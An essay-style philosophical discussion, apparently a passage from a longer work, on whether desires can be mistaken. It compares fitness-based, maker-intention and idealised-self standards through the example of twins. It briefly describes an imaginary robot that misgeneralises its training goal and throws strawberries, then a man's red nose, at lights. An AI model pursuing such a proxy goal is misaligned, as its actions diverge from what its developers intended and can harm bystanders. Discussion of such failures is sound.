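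In another experiment, food was kept in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best rewards made opening a box attractive in itself, so agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when food arrived. Agents whose rewards tracked only fitness had to start learning when the food appeared. Real animals may be curious for a similar reason. Singh, Lewis and colleagues mention in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

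The researchers chose what counted as fitness and searched the possible rewards themselves, so these simulations show what selection could favour, not what it did favour. But they do rule out a crude version of the fitness standard, in which any desire for something other than fitness is mistaken. Wanting water or open boxes for their own sake was not an error in these agents, even though neither added any fitness directly.

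### Harmful dysfunction

Psychiatrists need to distinguish a mental disorder from behaviour that is merely unusual or unwelcome. The American scholar Jerome Wakefield proposed that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some mechanism in the person fails to perform the function for which it evolved, and that this failure does harm. Whether a mechanism is failing is a factual question, but whether the result is harmful depends on people's values.

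Cosmides and Tooby (1999), in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*, accept this definition and show that conditions often meet only one half of it. Male sexual jealousy probably spread because jealous men were less likely to raise other men's children. It can ruin a man's life and endanger his partner while working as it evolved to, so if health meant only the absence of dysfunction, some abusive husbands would count as healthy. Cosmides and Tooby also list dysfunctions that people value, including being a scholar, adopting a child, seeking out risk, and being more forgiving or less interested in having children than was useful to our ancestors.

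Both of Bea's desires are on that list. The classification is debatable, since Penke and his colleagues think selection may have kept both bold and cautious people in the population, in which case a taste for risk need not be a dysfunction. But even if Cosmides and Tooby have classified her desires correctly, it does not follow, on their own view, that Bea needs treatment. They say that an evolutionary standard gives no "privileged platform" for ranking some values above others. Wakefield's definition has the same implication, because it does not count a harmless dysfunction as a disorder.

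### Irrational emotions

Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, use the current-fitness version of the standard. They call an emotion irrational if it lowers inclusive fitness in the person's actual environment. Many emotions depend on a person's goals, norms and values, and Sripada and Stich describe two ways these can go wrong.

One is inertia, when a value outlasts the conditions that made it useful. A strong fear of enclosed spaces may have kept people out of deep caves, but it now keeps them out of lifts and underground trains. Culture can be slow to change as well. Sripada and Stich argue that the southern students who bristled at an insult had inherited values suited to herders without police, although their families had lived in towns for generations and worked in business or the professions. On their account, the southerners were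 the ones with the mistaken value, a question the experiments had left open. The evidence for this is indirect, since it rests on the disappearance of the herding life. A direct test would have to compare the number of children and grandchildren of men with and without such values.

The other way is an inevitable misfire, in which a useful mechanism sometimes gives a bad result. A rat that feels sick within 12 hours of eating a new food will avoid that food, even if something else made it ill. About 30 per cent of Americans report a similar aversion. Learning from a single bad experience is a sensible precaution against poison, but it leaves many people disgusted by harmless food. Similarly, people who imitate someone successful can't easily tell which habits produced the success, so they may copy a pointless food taboo along with a good hunting technique.

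### Biological mistakes

Even healthy domestic hens with normal eyesight will try to hatch golf balls, because hens cannot tell a golf ball from an egg. Oderberg and colleagues argue that such a hen has made a mistake without any malfunction. They also distinguish mistakes from things that merely happen to an organism, such as the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs.

In their theory, an organism makes a mistake when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its surroundings, whatever those are. Acting effectively means, at a minimum, surviving, staying healthy and reproducing. The theory does not define mistakes by the history of selection, so a male glow-worm that cannot find a mate among city lights can be making a mistake even though its eyes work as they evolved to.

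This theory fits hens and glow-worms better than one that recognises only malfunctions, but it is less help with people's values. It is about mistaken actions, and the same desire can lead to a successful action or a mistaken one. A desire to sit on eggs leads one hen to hatch a chick and another to sit on a golf ball. The theory also needs an account of what an organism ought to achieve. In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026) say they are not trying to explain where biological standards of correctness come from. If acting effectively means surviving and reproducing, Bea makes a mistake every time she climbs a dangerous mountain. If it means flourishing, which they also mention, the theory needs an account of what flourishing is for Bea.

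### A proposed theory of errors

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post about artificial intelligence, proposes the fitness standard for developers who want an AI system to learn human values and need to tell it what those values are. The author suggests defining them as the preferences that humans evolved to have, and hopes that evolutionary psychology will also provide a "theory of errors" about when people's values go wrong.

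The author then uses the taste for sugar to ask whether an AI system should respect the tastes people have or the tastes they would have if they had fully adapted to modern life. The author admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this, and suggests asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This replaces fitness with the idealised self as the standard in the cases that the theory of errors was supposed to settle. One commenter objected that evolved values also conflict with each other and include loyalty to one's own tribe, so they are a poor guide for a system meant to serve everyone.

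### Which function?

Toads snap at worms and at pieces of cardboard that look like worms. According to Neander, scientists who study the toad's nervous system describe this response as appropriate. When a toad snaps at cardboard, the mechanism has worked if it evolved to make toads snap at worm-shaped things, but failed if it evolved to get them food. Both accounts of what it evolved to do are true of the toad's history, because its ancestors got food by snapping at worm-shaped things.

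The same problem arises for a person who wants another slice of cake:

| What the taste for sugar evolved to do | Does it do this here? |
|---|---|
| Make sweet things attractive | Yes |
| Get people to eat food that is rich in energy | Yes |
| Keep people well nourished | No, if cake replaces better food |
| Help people pass on their genes | Only if wanting cake leaves them with more descendants |

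Anyone who calls the desire mistaken has to choose a row. Garson's definition favours the top one, because he thinks a trait malfunctions when it cannot perform its "most proximal function", the most immediate thing it evolved to do. That rule is reasonable for doctors, who need to know which part has failed. But it makes mistaken desires very rare, because when people find something attractive, their brains are nearly always working as they evolved to. The bottom row would make mistaken desires very common.

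It is also unclear whose fitness should count. With bet-hedging, a preference could be bad for one fly but good for its lineage. Genes within a single body can compete too. Only mothers pass on the genes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Cosmides and Tooby point out that a mitochondrial gene could therefore spread by killing male embryos, which cannot pass it on, even though this harms the mother's other genes. Selection would favour that gene, but no mother would judge her own desires by how well it spread.

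### Childlessness and help to strangers

Suppose that we settle these questions and judge each desire by its effect on a person's inclusive fitness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping someone else at a cost to oneself:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the other person gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full sisters, r is 0.5, so a woman who gives up one child to help her sister breaks even when her sister has two extra children as a result. For unrelated strangers, r is 0, so giving up any offspring to help one fails the test unless the helper gets something in return.

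By this measure, giving a kidney to a stranger is a mistake, and so is adopting an unrelated child. Bea and Ana are identical twins, so r is 1, and Ana's children carry as many of Bea's genes as Bea's own would. If Bea would otherwise have had two children, she could make up for having none by helping Ana raise two more than Ana could have raised alone. Whether Bea's choice to be childless was mistaken would therefore depend on whether she spent her free time looking after Ana's children or in the Himalayas.

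A defender could fall back on the version that counts a desire as mistaken only when the mechanism producing it is broken. People's compassion may have evolved in small groups, where most of those they helped were relatives or could return the favour. In that case, the kidney donor's compassion is working as it evolved to, and only the circumstances are new. The desire to have children may also have evolved to compete with other desires, so that people would have fewer children when raising them was hard. This version no longer counts kindness or childlessness as mistaken, but it counts few other desires as mistaken either. Even jealousy and a love of revenge are not mistaken by this standard if they work as they evolved to.

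### From what was selected to what to want

If biologists proved that Bea's lack of interest in children was a dysfunction, she would learn something about her brain, but she could accept the finding and still ask why she should want children. The man in the petrol example has no such question once he reads the label, because he never wanted to drink petrol. Bea may want to pass on her genes much less than she wants to climb, if she wants to pass them on at all.

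Some philosophers think that biology and value are more closely connected than this. In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, Richards (2005) argues that fitness is the fundamental concept of value for humans and all other creatures. On his view, a thing is good only in relation to something else. Feathers are good for a penguin in the cold but would be no good for a tapeworm in a gut. It is then a fact that children are good for Bea's fitness, but there are similar facts about anything that can go well or badly, such as the fact that a wet summer is good for slugs. Bea still needs a reason to judge her life by what is good for her fitness rather than, for example, by what is good for her climbing.

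The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that moral faults are the same kind of defect as those found in plants and animals. We judge living things by how their species lives. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective, and so is a wolf that shares the kill but never joins the hunt. Humans depend on being able to trust each other, so a person who breaks promises whenever it is convenient also lacks something their species needs.

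Foot replies that her theory is not about past selection. If it were, the objection from Bea would apply to it directly. She uses "function" to mean the part a trait plays in the life of the species, not the history that produced it. She also denies that her theory condemns people like Bea. She thinks being unable to have children is a defect in a human body, but choosing not to have them need not be a defective choice, because the human good includes much more than survival and reproduction.

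This lets the theory avoid absurd conclusions, but its standard no longer comes mainly from biology. Jealousy and favouring one's own group are as much a part of how humans live as keeping promises is. To count promise-keeping as a virtue and the other two as faults, Foot needs a view about which parts of human life are worth having. Observing how humans live does not provide that view, although observing oaks does show what roots they need.

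### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution may be more useful for raising doubts about values than for correcting them. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution creates a problem for realists about value. Selection has strongly influenced what humans care about. Nearly everyone thinks that their own survival matters and that they have special reasons to look after their children, attitudes that would have helped their ancestors to reproduce. A realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truth about value, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

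If selection has pushed our values in directions unrelated to the truth, they could match it only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection would not solve the problem, because when we reflect we test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced those too.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who recognised the truth about value. A similar claim is plausible for beliefs about predators, since a person who cannot tell where the tiger is will probably be eaten. But parents who care about their children leave more descendants whether or not children have any independent value. Caring spread because it leads parents to feed and protect their children, and we don't need to add that caring is correct to explain this. Darwin remarked that if people had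 evolved to live like hive bees, sisters would think it their duty to kill their brothers.

Some realists reply that the match between our values and the truth need not be a coincidence. If survival is good, then selection pushed us towards the truth by making us value survival, without our ancestors having to detect that truth. Street objects that this assumes one of the values in question. The realist can answer that we also have to trust our eyes when we check our eyesight. But we can test our eyesight by whether we walk into things, and it is hard to see what the equivalent test would be for a basic desire.

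Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so there was never an independent truth for selection to miss. She therefore does not conclude that all our values are mistaken. For anyone who does believe in an independent truth, her argument casts more doubt on Ana's desire for children than on Bea's lack of it, even though Bea is the one who is mistaken by the fitness standard. This is because selection would have made people want children whether or not having them was good. Her argument also casts some doubt on Bea's love of mountains, which may draw on evolved tastes for novelty and challenge.

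## Do the intentions of parents or makers set a standard?

Unlike natural selection, Ana and Bea's parents had an intention. They wanted both twins to become doctors and spent twenty years trying to raise them that way. If the maker's intention is the standard, either twin is mistaken if she does not want to be a doctor.

This standard works well for tools. Of two physically identical blunt knives, one could be faulty and the other not, solely because one maker meant the knife to cut and the other meant it to be a harmless stage prop. The calculator comparison relies on the same idea, because a calculator that gets a sum wrong is faulty only if its makers meant it to do arithmetic.

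### Plantinga's design plan

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed this idea into a theory of knowledge in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He holds that artefacts and living things have a design plan, which specifies what a thing should do in various circumstances and for what purpose. For example, a resting human heart should beat about 55 to 80 times a minute, and one that beats 10 times is not working properly. Plantinga initially leaves open whether evolution could supply the plan without a designer, but in his central cases someone designed the thing for a purpose.

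On his theory, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in suitable surroundings, under a good design that aims at truth. If a tumour caused someone to believe that he had a tumour, his belief would be true, but it would not be knowledge, because his faculties were not designed to produce beliefs that way.

Someone could extend the theory to desires and call a desire correct if it comes from faculties working as their designer intended. This would give "working properly" a meaning, which the argument from similarity did not. The standard also wouldn't depend on what Bea enjoys or how many descendants she leaves. The case is stronger for people who believe that God made them. If God meant people to love their neighbours, someone who feels no such love has something wrong with them, however content they are.

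But a maker's plan can conflict with the maker's purpose. Plantinga imagines a refrigerator that is meant to stay at 33°F but is so badly designed that it stays between 70°F and 85°F. It works as planned without fulfilling its purpose. He also imagines a radio that is hit by a small rock and, by luck, then receives more stations with less static. It now fulfils its purpose by departing from its plan, and Plantinga thinks it unclear whether it is working properly. Bea may resemble the radio. Suppose her parents wanted her to be a doctor so that she would have a satisfying life, and climbing gives her one. Then their wish for her to be a doctor was a derived desire, and they were mistaken rather than Bea.

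A thing can also have more than one designer. Plantinga notes that if he reverses a circuit to turn his refrigerator into a food warmer, it works properly by the new plan and badly by the old one. Graham uses this point against him in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*. Plantinga had described a tyrant whose scientists give his victims a mutation that leaves them nearly blind and makes it agony to use their eyes. The tyrant's followers kill those without the mutation, so selection favours it. Plantinga meant this as a counterexample to theories that derive functions from selection, since the painful eyes are surely not working properly. Graham replies that the eyes also count as working properly on Plantinga's own theory, because the tyrant is an intelligent designer who redesigned them to hurt.

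Plantinga can still deny that such redesigned faculties give their owners knowledge, because he requires the design to aim at truth and to be good at reaching it. If a clumsy angel had designed people so that nearly all their beliefs were false, those beliefs would not count as knowledge just because they followed her plan. So whether a belief is in good order depends on truth as well as the designer's intention, and the designer does not determine what is true.

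There is no agreed standard for desires that corresponds to truth for beliefs. If a tyrant redesigned his victims to want to serve him, anyone who thought their new desire was mistaken would need a standard that his plan fails to meet. Believers can say that God's intentions differ from the tyrant's because God is good. But then a desire is correct at least partly because what God intends is good, and not only because a maker intended it.

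### Sartre and the paper-knife

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people have no design plan. *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (Sartre, 1946) describes a craftsman who has an idea of a paper-knife, and knows what it is for, before he makes it. According to Sartre, people who believe in a creator usually think of God as such a craftsman, with an idea of man in mind. Sartre was an atheist, and he concluded that human beings exist first and define themselves afterwards through what they do. He argued that there is no human nature, because "there is no God to have a conception ...".

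This conclusion does not follow. Natural selection could give people a shared nature, including a taste for sugar and a fear of charging bulls, without anyone having an idea of it beforehand. And even if God does not exist, many parents have a fairly detailed idea of the child they want.

A better reply to such parents comes from another part of the lecture, where Sartre recalls the story of Abraham, whom an angel ordered to sacrifice his son. Anyone in that position would have to decide whether the angel was real and whether the order was really for him. So even a direct command from a maker leaves a person to judge what it means and whether to follow it. Unlike a paper-knife, Bea can consider what her makers intended and disagree. This does not prove her right, since a soldier can also reject a sensible order. But if she asks her parents why she should want to be a doctor, "because we meant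 you to" is not an answer.

### Habermas on designed children

Parents influence what their children want by how they raise them, and some may one day try to do so by choosing or editing their children's genes. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) argues that these are very different. A child whose parents hope to raise a musician can answer back. Even if she is too young to follow their reasons, she can reconsider them as an adult and reject them. She cannot argue with a gene, which he calls a "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". Genetic design also makes the relationship permanently one-sided, because the child can never design her parents in return. Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme conditions that almost anyone would want to avoid, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

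Habermas accepts that a child may adopt her parents' aim. If they gave her a talent for mathematics and she is glad to develop it, he sees no fundamental difference between hopes passed on through her genes and hopes passed on through her upbringing. He worries about "dissonant cases", in which she wants something else. If the parents' intention sets the standard, her desire is mistaken. Habermas instead faults the parents, for committing her to a plan that she rejects and cannot undo. If their plan has authority over her only once she has made it her own, the standard is her judgement rather than their intention.

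Critics often object that Habermas overestimates the influence of genes. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* points out that a genome is one of many influences on how an organism develops, not a program for it. Ana and Bea have almost the same genes and still want different things, so parents who edited an embryo could not count on getting the values they wanted. Habermas partly anticipated this objection. He says that his concern does not depend on how much genes determine, because simply knowing that someone else designed her could change how a person sees herself. He also admits that people might get used to the idea and stop minding. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, likewise argues that critics misread him as making a causal claim. But the more his case rests on what the child knows, the less gene editing differs from upbringing,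 since a woman can also know that her parents drilled her at the piano from the age of three, and she cannot undo those years either.

### Mele's zygote

In 2006, the American philosopher Alfred Mele described a case in which a maker's design works exactly as intended. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws fix everything that will happen, and she knows enough about both to predict the results of her actions. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Nobody forces or deceives Ernie. He is healthy, well informed and self-controlled, and he acts as he does because he has thought about it and judged it best.

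Mele used the case to examine an argument about free will. According to the argument, Ernie is not free because of how Diana made him, and in a deterministic universe no ordinary zygote differs from his in any way that matters, so nobody there is free. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is free.

Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, argues that Diana's intentions do not affect whether Ernie is responsible for what he does. He imagines other origins for Ernie. In one, Mary and her partner conceive him despite using contraception. In another, a robot at a clinic implants the zygote because a random-number generator produced a 1. Ernie still grows up and acts in the same way, and Fischer cannot see why events thirty years earlier should affect his responsibility.

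Similar variations test the maker's standard. Suppose the act is giving a kidney to a stranger, and Ernie wants to help the stranger for the stranger's sake.

| How Ernie came to exist | His desire by the maker's standard |
|---|---|
| Diana made him so that he would help the stranger | Correct |
| Diana meant him to care only about himself, but miscalculated | Mistaken |
| A robot implanted the zygote at random, and nobody had any plans for him | Neither |

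Ernie, the stranger and the kidney are the same in every row. A defender of the makers' standard can accept this, because the two identical knives also differ only in what their makers intended. It is harder to accept that if Diana had made Ernie to poison a village well, his desire to poison it would be correct. Her success would guarantee only that he wants what she meant him to want, and if she was wrong to want the well poisoned, she would have passed her mistake on to him.

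### Trivers on parents and children

Parents' intentions can conflict with a child's fitness even if parents want exactly what evolution would lead them to want. The American biologist Robert Trivers showed this in 1974 with the same reasoning as Hamilton's rule. Suppose Ana has a younger brother, and helping him would lower her reproductive success by 2 units and raise his by 3. Their parents are equally related to both children, so for them his gain of 3 outweighs her loss of 2. But Ana shares only half of her brother's genes, so his 3 units count as 1.5 for her, which is less than the 2 she loses.

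| Benefit to the brother, if helping costs Ana 2 | Does helping serve the parents' fitness? | Does it serve Ana's? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No (1.5 is less than 2) |
| 5 | Yes | Yes (2.5 is more than 2) |

The conflict arises whenever the benefit is more than the cost but less than twice the cost. If Ana grows up as generous as her parents hoped, her desire to help in such cases is correct by their intention and mistaken by her own fitness. If she grows up less generous and doesn't want to help, the reverse is true. Trivers inferred that some of what parents teach serves their own genes at the child's expense, and that children have probably evolved to resist some of it.

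The calculation shows what selection would favour, but real parents want many things unrelated to their genes. Ana and Bea also have no such conflict, because a benefit of 3 to an identical twin counts as a full 3.

Burhoe, in *What Specifies the Values of the Man-Made Man?* (1971), thought that any human maker is ultimately subject to nature. People may redesign their genes and cultures, but only designs that sustain life will last, just as the same laws of aerodynamics determine which birds and which aeroplanes can fly. This may predict well which values will survive, but Bea could ask why she should care about that, just as she could ask why she should care about her fitness.

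### Which intention counts?

Ana and Bea's parents agreed on what they wanted, but many parents don't. If their mother had wanted doctors and their father had wanted farmers, each twin would have been mistaken by the standard of at least one parent's intention, whatever career she wanted. Sartre describes a pupil in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces. His parents were quarrelling, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, so telling him to want whatever his parents intended would hardly have helped him choose.

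Parents also change their minds. If Bea's parents come to admire her climbing and stop hoping she will become a doctor, her desire goes from mistaken to correct by this standard, although nothing about Bea or the mountains has changed. A defender could say that only the parents' intention at her birth counts, but it is hard to see why that intention should matter more than what they want for her now that they know her.

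Even a settled intention may be hard for a child to discover. *Book Review: A Clinical Introduction To Lacanian Psychoanalysis*, a blog essay, quotes the psychoanalyst Bruce Fink on how children try to work out what their parents want. Parents often say only what they do not want, and punish children afterwards for getting it wrong. Fink reports that his patients describe their parents' wishes very differently from how their siblings do, even when the siblings are twins. He concludes that nobody can know these wishes in an absolute sense, only interpret them.

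Fink's evidence comes from what people say in therapy, and the siblings' disagreement does not prove that there was no right answer. One twin may have misread her parents. But Fink's observation suggests another way twins could come to have different values. Ana and Bea might both have tried to become what their parents wanted, but formed different ideas of what that was.

The essay compares this with the difficulty of giving an artificial intelligence the goals its developers intend. It describes an imaginary robot that is rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. During training, strawberries are the only red things around and the bucket's glint is the brightest light, so the robot learns to throw red things at lights. When the programmers later use it at night, it throws strawberries at a streetlight, and then a man's red nose. The robot is clearly faulty by the standard of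 its makers' intention, because they wanted one simple thing and built it only to do that, whereas few parents have a child for a single purpose.

### A being with no maker

In a 1987 passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a person whom nobody made. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson claimed that the copy could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts. *What really lives in the swamp* describes an opposing argument from people who find it obvious that such a creature would see, plan and wonder.

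If Davidson is right, Swampman has no desires that could be mistaken. If Davidson is wrong, Swampman has desires, but none of them can be mistaken by the maker's standard, because nobody intended him to have them, or by the standard of proper function, because he has no ancestors.

But it seems that Swampman's desires could be mistaken even though he has no parents or maker. Suppose the lightning had copied the man who wanted a gin and tonic. If the copy reached for the petrol, he would be making the same mistake as the original, and he could discover it by reading the label. That mistake concerns a derived desire. For a basic desire, suppose instead that the lightning had copied a man who wants revenge for its own sake but would lose that desire if he thought about it calmly. If this makes the original's desire mistaken, it is hard to see why the copy's would not be mistaken too.

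## Can a person's own informed judgement, or the good itself, show a desire to be mistaken?

The standard of the idealised self counts a desire as mistaken if the person would not have it after informed and careful reflection or, in some versions, would not then want their actual self to have it. The man who wants revenge would lose that desire if he thought about it calmly, so by this standard it is mistaken, regardless of whether it came from evolution, his parents or a bolt of lightning.

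### Brandt, Railton and Smith

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the facts relevant to a desire, at the times when they could affect it. Nobody praises, scolds or persuades him. If the desire would fade under this treatment, Brandt called it irrational. For example, someone might hoard money in old age, with no plan to spend it, because he grew up poor. If he thought of his full bank account each time he felt the urge to save, the urge might weaken.

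Brandt's test can show a fault in a basic desire, such as the hoarder's desire for money for its own sake. Reading the label on the petrol could not do that. But a desire that someone learned very early might survive any amount of information, and Brandt accepted that it would then be rational by his definition. The test therefore can't distinguish a desire that has reasons in its favour from one that information merely fails to remove.

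A fully informed tourist would not want a map, because she would already know the way, but the actual tourist is not wrong to want one. The American philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead.

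Michael Smith, the moral realist, has a similar theory, but he also expects a fully rational person's desires to fit together and support one another. In one of his examples, a squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. A fully rational version of him would feel no such urge and would go over to shake hands. But the actual player might lose control if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

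Railton and Smith differ over whether idealised selves would agree with one another. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on Lonnie's own body, character and circumstances, so another person's informed self could want something else. Smith holds that all fully rational people would converge on what to want in any given circumstances. If they would not, he argues, nobody has the kind of reasons that people think they have. The debate over reflection showed that such convergence is far from certain.

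Smith's theory can allow that neither Ana nor Bea is mistaken, though it seems to imply that one of them must be. Smith counts some of a person's tastes among their circumstances, so two rational people can agree that a beer drinker should go to the pub and a wine drinker to the wine bar. The twins' rational selves might likewise agree that a woman who longs for children should have them and that one who loves mountains should climb. This works only if the twins' desires are like a taste for beer. If Ana's desire is more like a judgement that raising children is the best thing to do with a life, her rational self and Bea's would have to agree about that too.

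### Repairing a desire that rests on a false belief

The idealised self is most useful when a desire is partly right. Suppose a believer longs to spend eternity in heaven praising God, and suppose there is no God. Rejecting her desire entirely would discard too much, because it probably combines several smaller desires.

She may think that humility is good, and she may love the ecstasy she feels during worship. Both desires can survive the loss of her belief. Whether her gratitude survives depends on whom she is grateful to. If she has only ever felt grateful to God, she will lose it. If she feels grateful to everyone who made her who she is, she can still be grateful to her parents and teachers. Her love of holiness has to be divided further, into things such as ritual and a sense of awe, before anyone can tell what it depends on.

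Her desire may contain a second mistake, one that doesn't depend on whether God exists. People tire of singing hymns after an hour or two. To enjoy it for ever, she would have to lose her sense of humour, her favourite films and most of what makes her who she is. She pictures herself in heaven, but the woman who would be happy there would hardly be her. If she understood this and still wanted to go, her desire would no longer be mistaken in this way.

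Hume could accept this repair, since it works by correcting her beliefs. But it doesn't produce a single answer. She may value holiness more than the sum of ritual, awe and its other parts, and no fact determines whether her idealised self should keep that extra value or treat it as a leftover effect of the false belief.

### Can one mind take in all the information?

If Bea is to compare climbing with raising children, full information must include what each life is like for the person living it, as well as the facts she could read in a book. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this about every life open to them. Some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. A member of a strict Amish community, for example, may live as she does partly because she does not know what other lives offer. An idealised self who knows about all of them cannot experience that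 ignorance at first hand.

A defender can suggest that the idealised self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and remembers them all at the end. Sobel doubted that we should trust the judgement of anyone who had lived and forgotten so many lives. He also worried that such a person might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves if we had severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

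In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati added that people understand lives from a particular point of view. Someone who is shy or quick to anger will find some experiences hard to appreciate, and a person who could appreciate them all would need a different character. But then it is unclear why the preferences of someone with that different character should have authority over the shy person's.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines and patterns of light, for reasons it cannot explain to him beyond a comparison with abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He might become this being if he learned enough, but he could not tell from that whether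 it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

These objections matter less when the choice is small. Lonnie's informed self needs to know about dehydration, not what it is like to be Amish. The objections matter a great deal for the twins' desires. Bea would probably have to come to love a child to learn what that is like, and she would then have a new desire as well as new information.

### Why idealise at all?

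David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies using the informed self's desires in these theories rather than the actual self's. We trust someone with good eyesight and a working watch to tell us the time because there is a correct time, whether or not anyone knows it, and such a person is more likely to get it right. But on most idealised-self theories, there is no independent fact about what Bea should want, and her idealised self's desires determine the answer. So the theorist can't say that the idealised self is better at detecting it.

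Sobel replied in 2009 that information is important because people want things as they really are, not as they imagine them. If Bea has never tasted either of two kinds of ice cream, she is choosing between guesses about how they taste. Sobel's point is a good reason to correct her picture of the ice cream, and also her picture of motherhood.

It doesn't justify everything these theories ask for. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings. Information plainly helps Alfred. But Carlsmith also describes Harriet, who knows all the facts and has a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail, which she wishes she didn't have. Many theorists would say that her idealised self lacks the sadistic desire, but they need to explain why her wish to be rid of it should take priority. They would probably answer that the wish is the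 better desire. That may be right, but it relies on a view about which desires are good.

### Different procedures, different selves

Carlsmith's main objection is that there are many ways to idealise someone. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. His present concern for others is mistaken if his idealised self has read the novel, but may be fine if it hasn't. He might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would think it had enlightened him.

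Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to find one that is best for everybody, whatever they now think. Full information is the obvious candidate, but as in the debate over reflection, the result may depend on the order in which someone learns things and how far they trust their intuitions.

The second approach is to use whichever procedure the person now favours. This makes their opinions about procedures infallible. Someone might prefer a way of reflecting that fixes their beliefs early and then shuts out new evidence, and under this approach that preference could not be mistaken.

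The third is to use the procedure that the person would choose once idealised, but working out what they would choose already requires a way of idealising them. A committee that cannot agree on how to vote has the same problem if it tries to settle the matter by voting. It also isn't enough that the person would approve of the procedure after going through it. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into wanting only paperclips, he would probably be grateful afterwards.

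Carlsmith still sees some use for idealised selves. Very few plausible versions of him would want to spend their resources eating bricks, so a desire to do that would be mistaken for him under almost any procedure. Where the versions disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which of them to listen to, and that this choice partly makes them who they are. In the words of a summary of the essay, "You have to actively create yourself, often in the here and now." Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed to think that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He answers that the friend could simply refuse to follow that self.

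If the friend may refuse, then the idealised self is an adviser, and a desire is not mistaken just because it differs from what that self would want. A doctor knows something about the patient's body that is true whatever the patient decides, but on Carlsmith's view the idealised self has no equivalent knowledge. A defender therefore can't answer just by pointing out that people also ignore good doctors.

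### The coherent Caligula

Some desires that seem terrible might survive any procedure for testing them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and has coherent desires. He can reflect on his cruelty without being troubled, because he cares about nothing that it would damage.

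Street discusses this Caligula in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, so she accepts that he makes no mistake and has good reason to torture people, though the rest of us have every reason to stop him. She also thinks he is much stranger than he first appears. Cruel people in real life usually want friendship or respect too, and they get angry when others treat them unfairly, so their cruelty may conflict with other things they value. This Caligula has none of these attachments, so he would be more like an alien than like any real emperor.

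This makes her conclusion easier to accept. A real sadist might well be mistaken by his own standards. But whether he is depends on what else he happens to want, and many people would say his desire is mistaken because of what it does to his victims.

Harmless desires raise the same difficulty. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, imagines Ruth, who feels a baffling urge to drink a can of paint, though she knows it would taste foul and make her ill. An idealised-self theory can dismiss the urge because it clashes with everything else she wants. But if she valued drinking things that are not food more than her health, the urge could pass the theory's test. McCormack does not rely much on this case, since a defender might find a version of the test that excludes the urge.

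One alternative is to accept that no basic desire is ever wholly mistaken. The philosopher Mark Schroeder argues that every desire gives a person some reason to act, and that we say there is "no reason" when the reason is too small to matter. He says we all have some reason to eat our cars, because they contain iron. Ruth would then have a tiny reason to drink the paint, which other reasons vastly outweigh. McCormack objects that Ruth herself sees no reason at all to drink it.

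### Desires as appearances of the good

If Ruth's urge is mistaken because there is nothing good about drinking paint, then the standard is the good itself, and a desire is correct if and only if its object is good. In *Desiderative Truth*, Lauria explains that "good" here covers pleasure, beauty and knowledge as well as morality, and that wanting something neither good nor bad is also incorrect.

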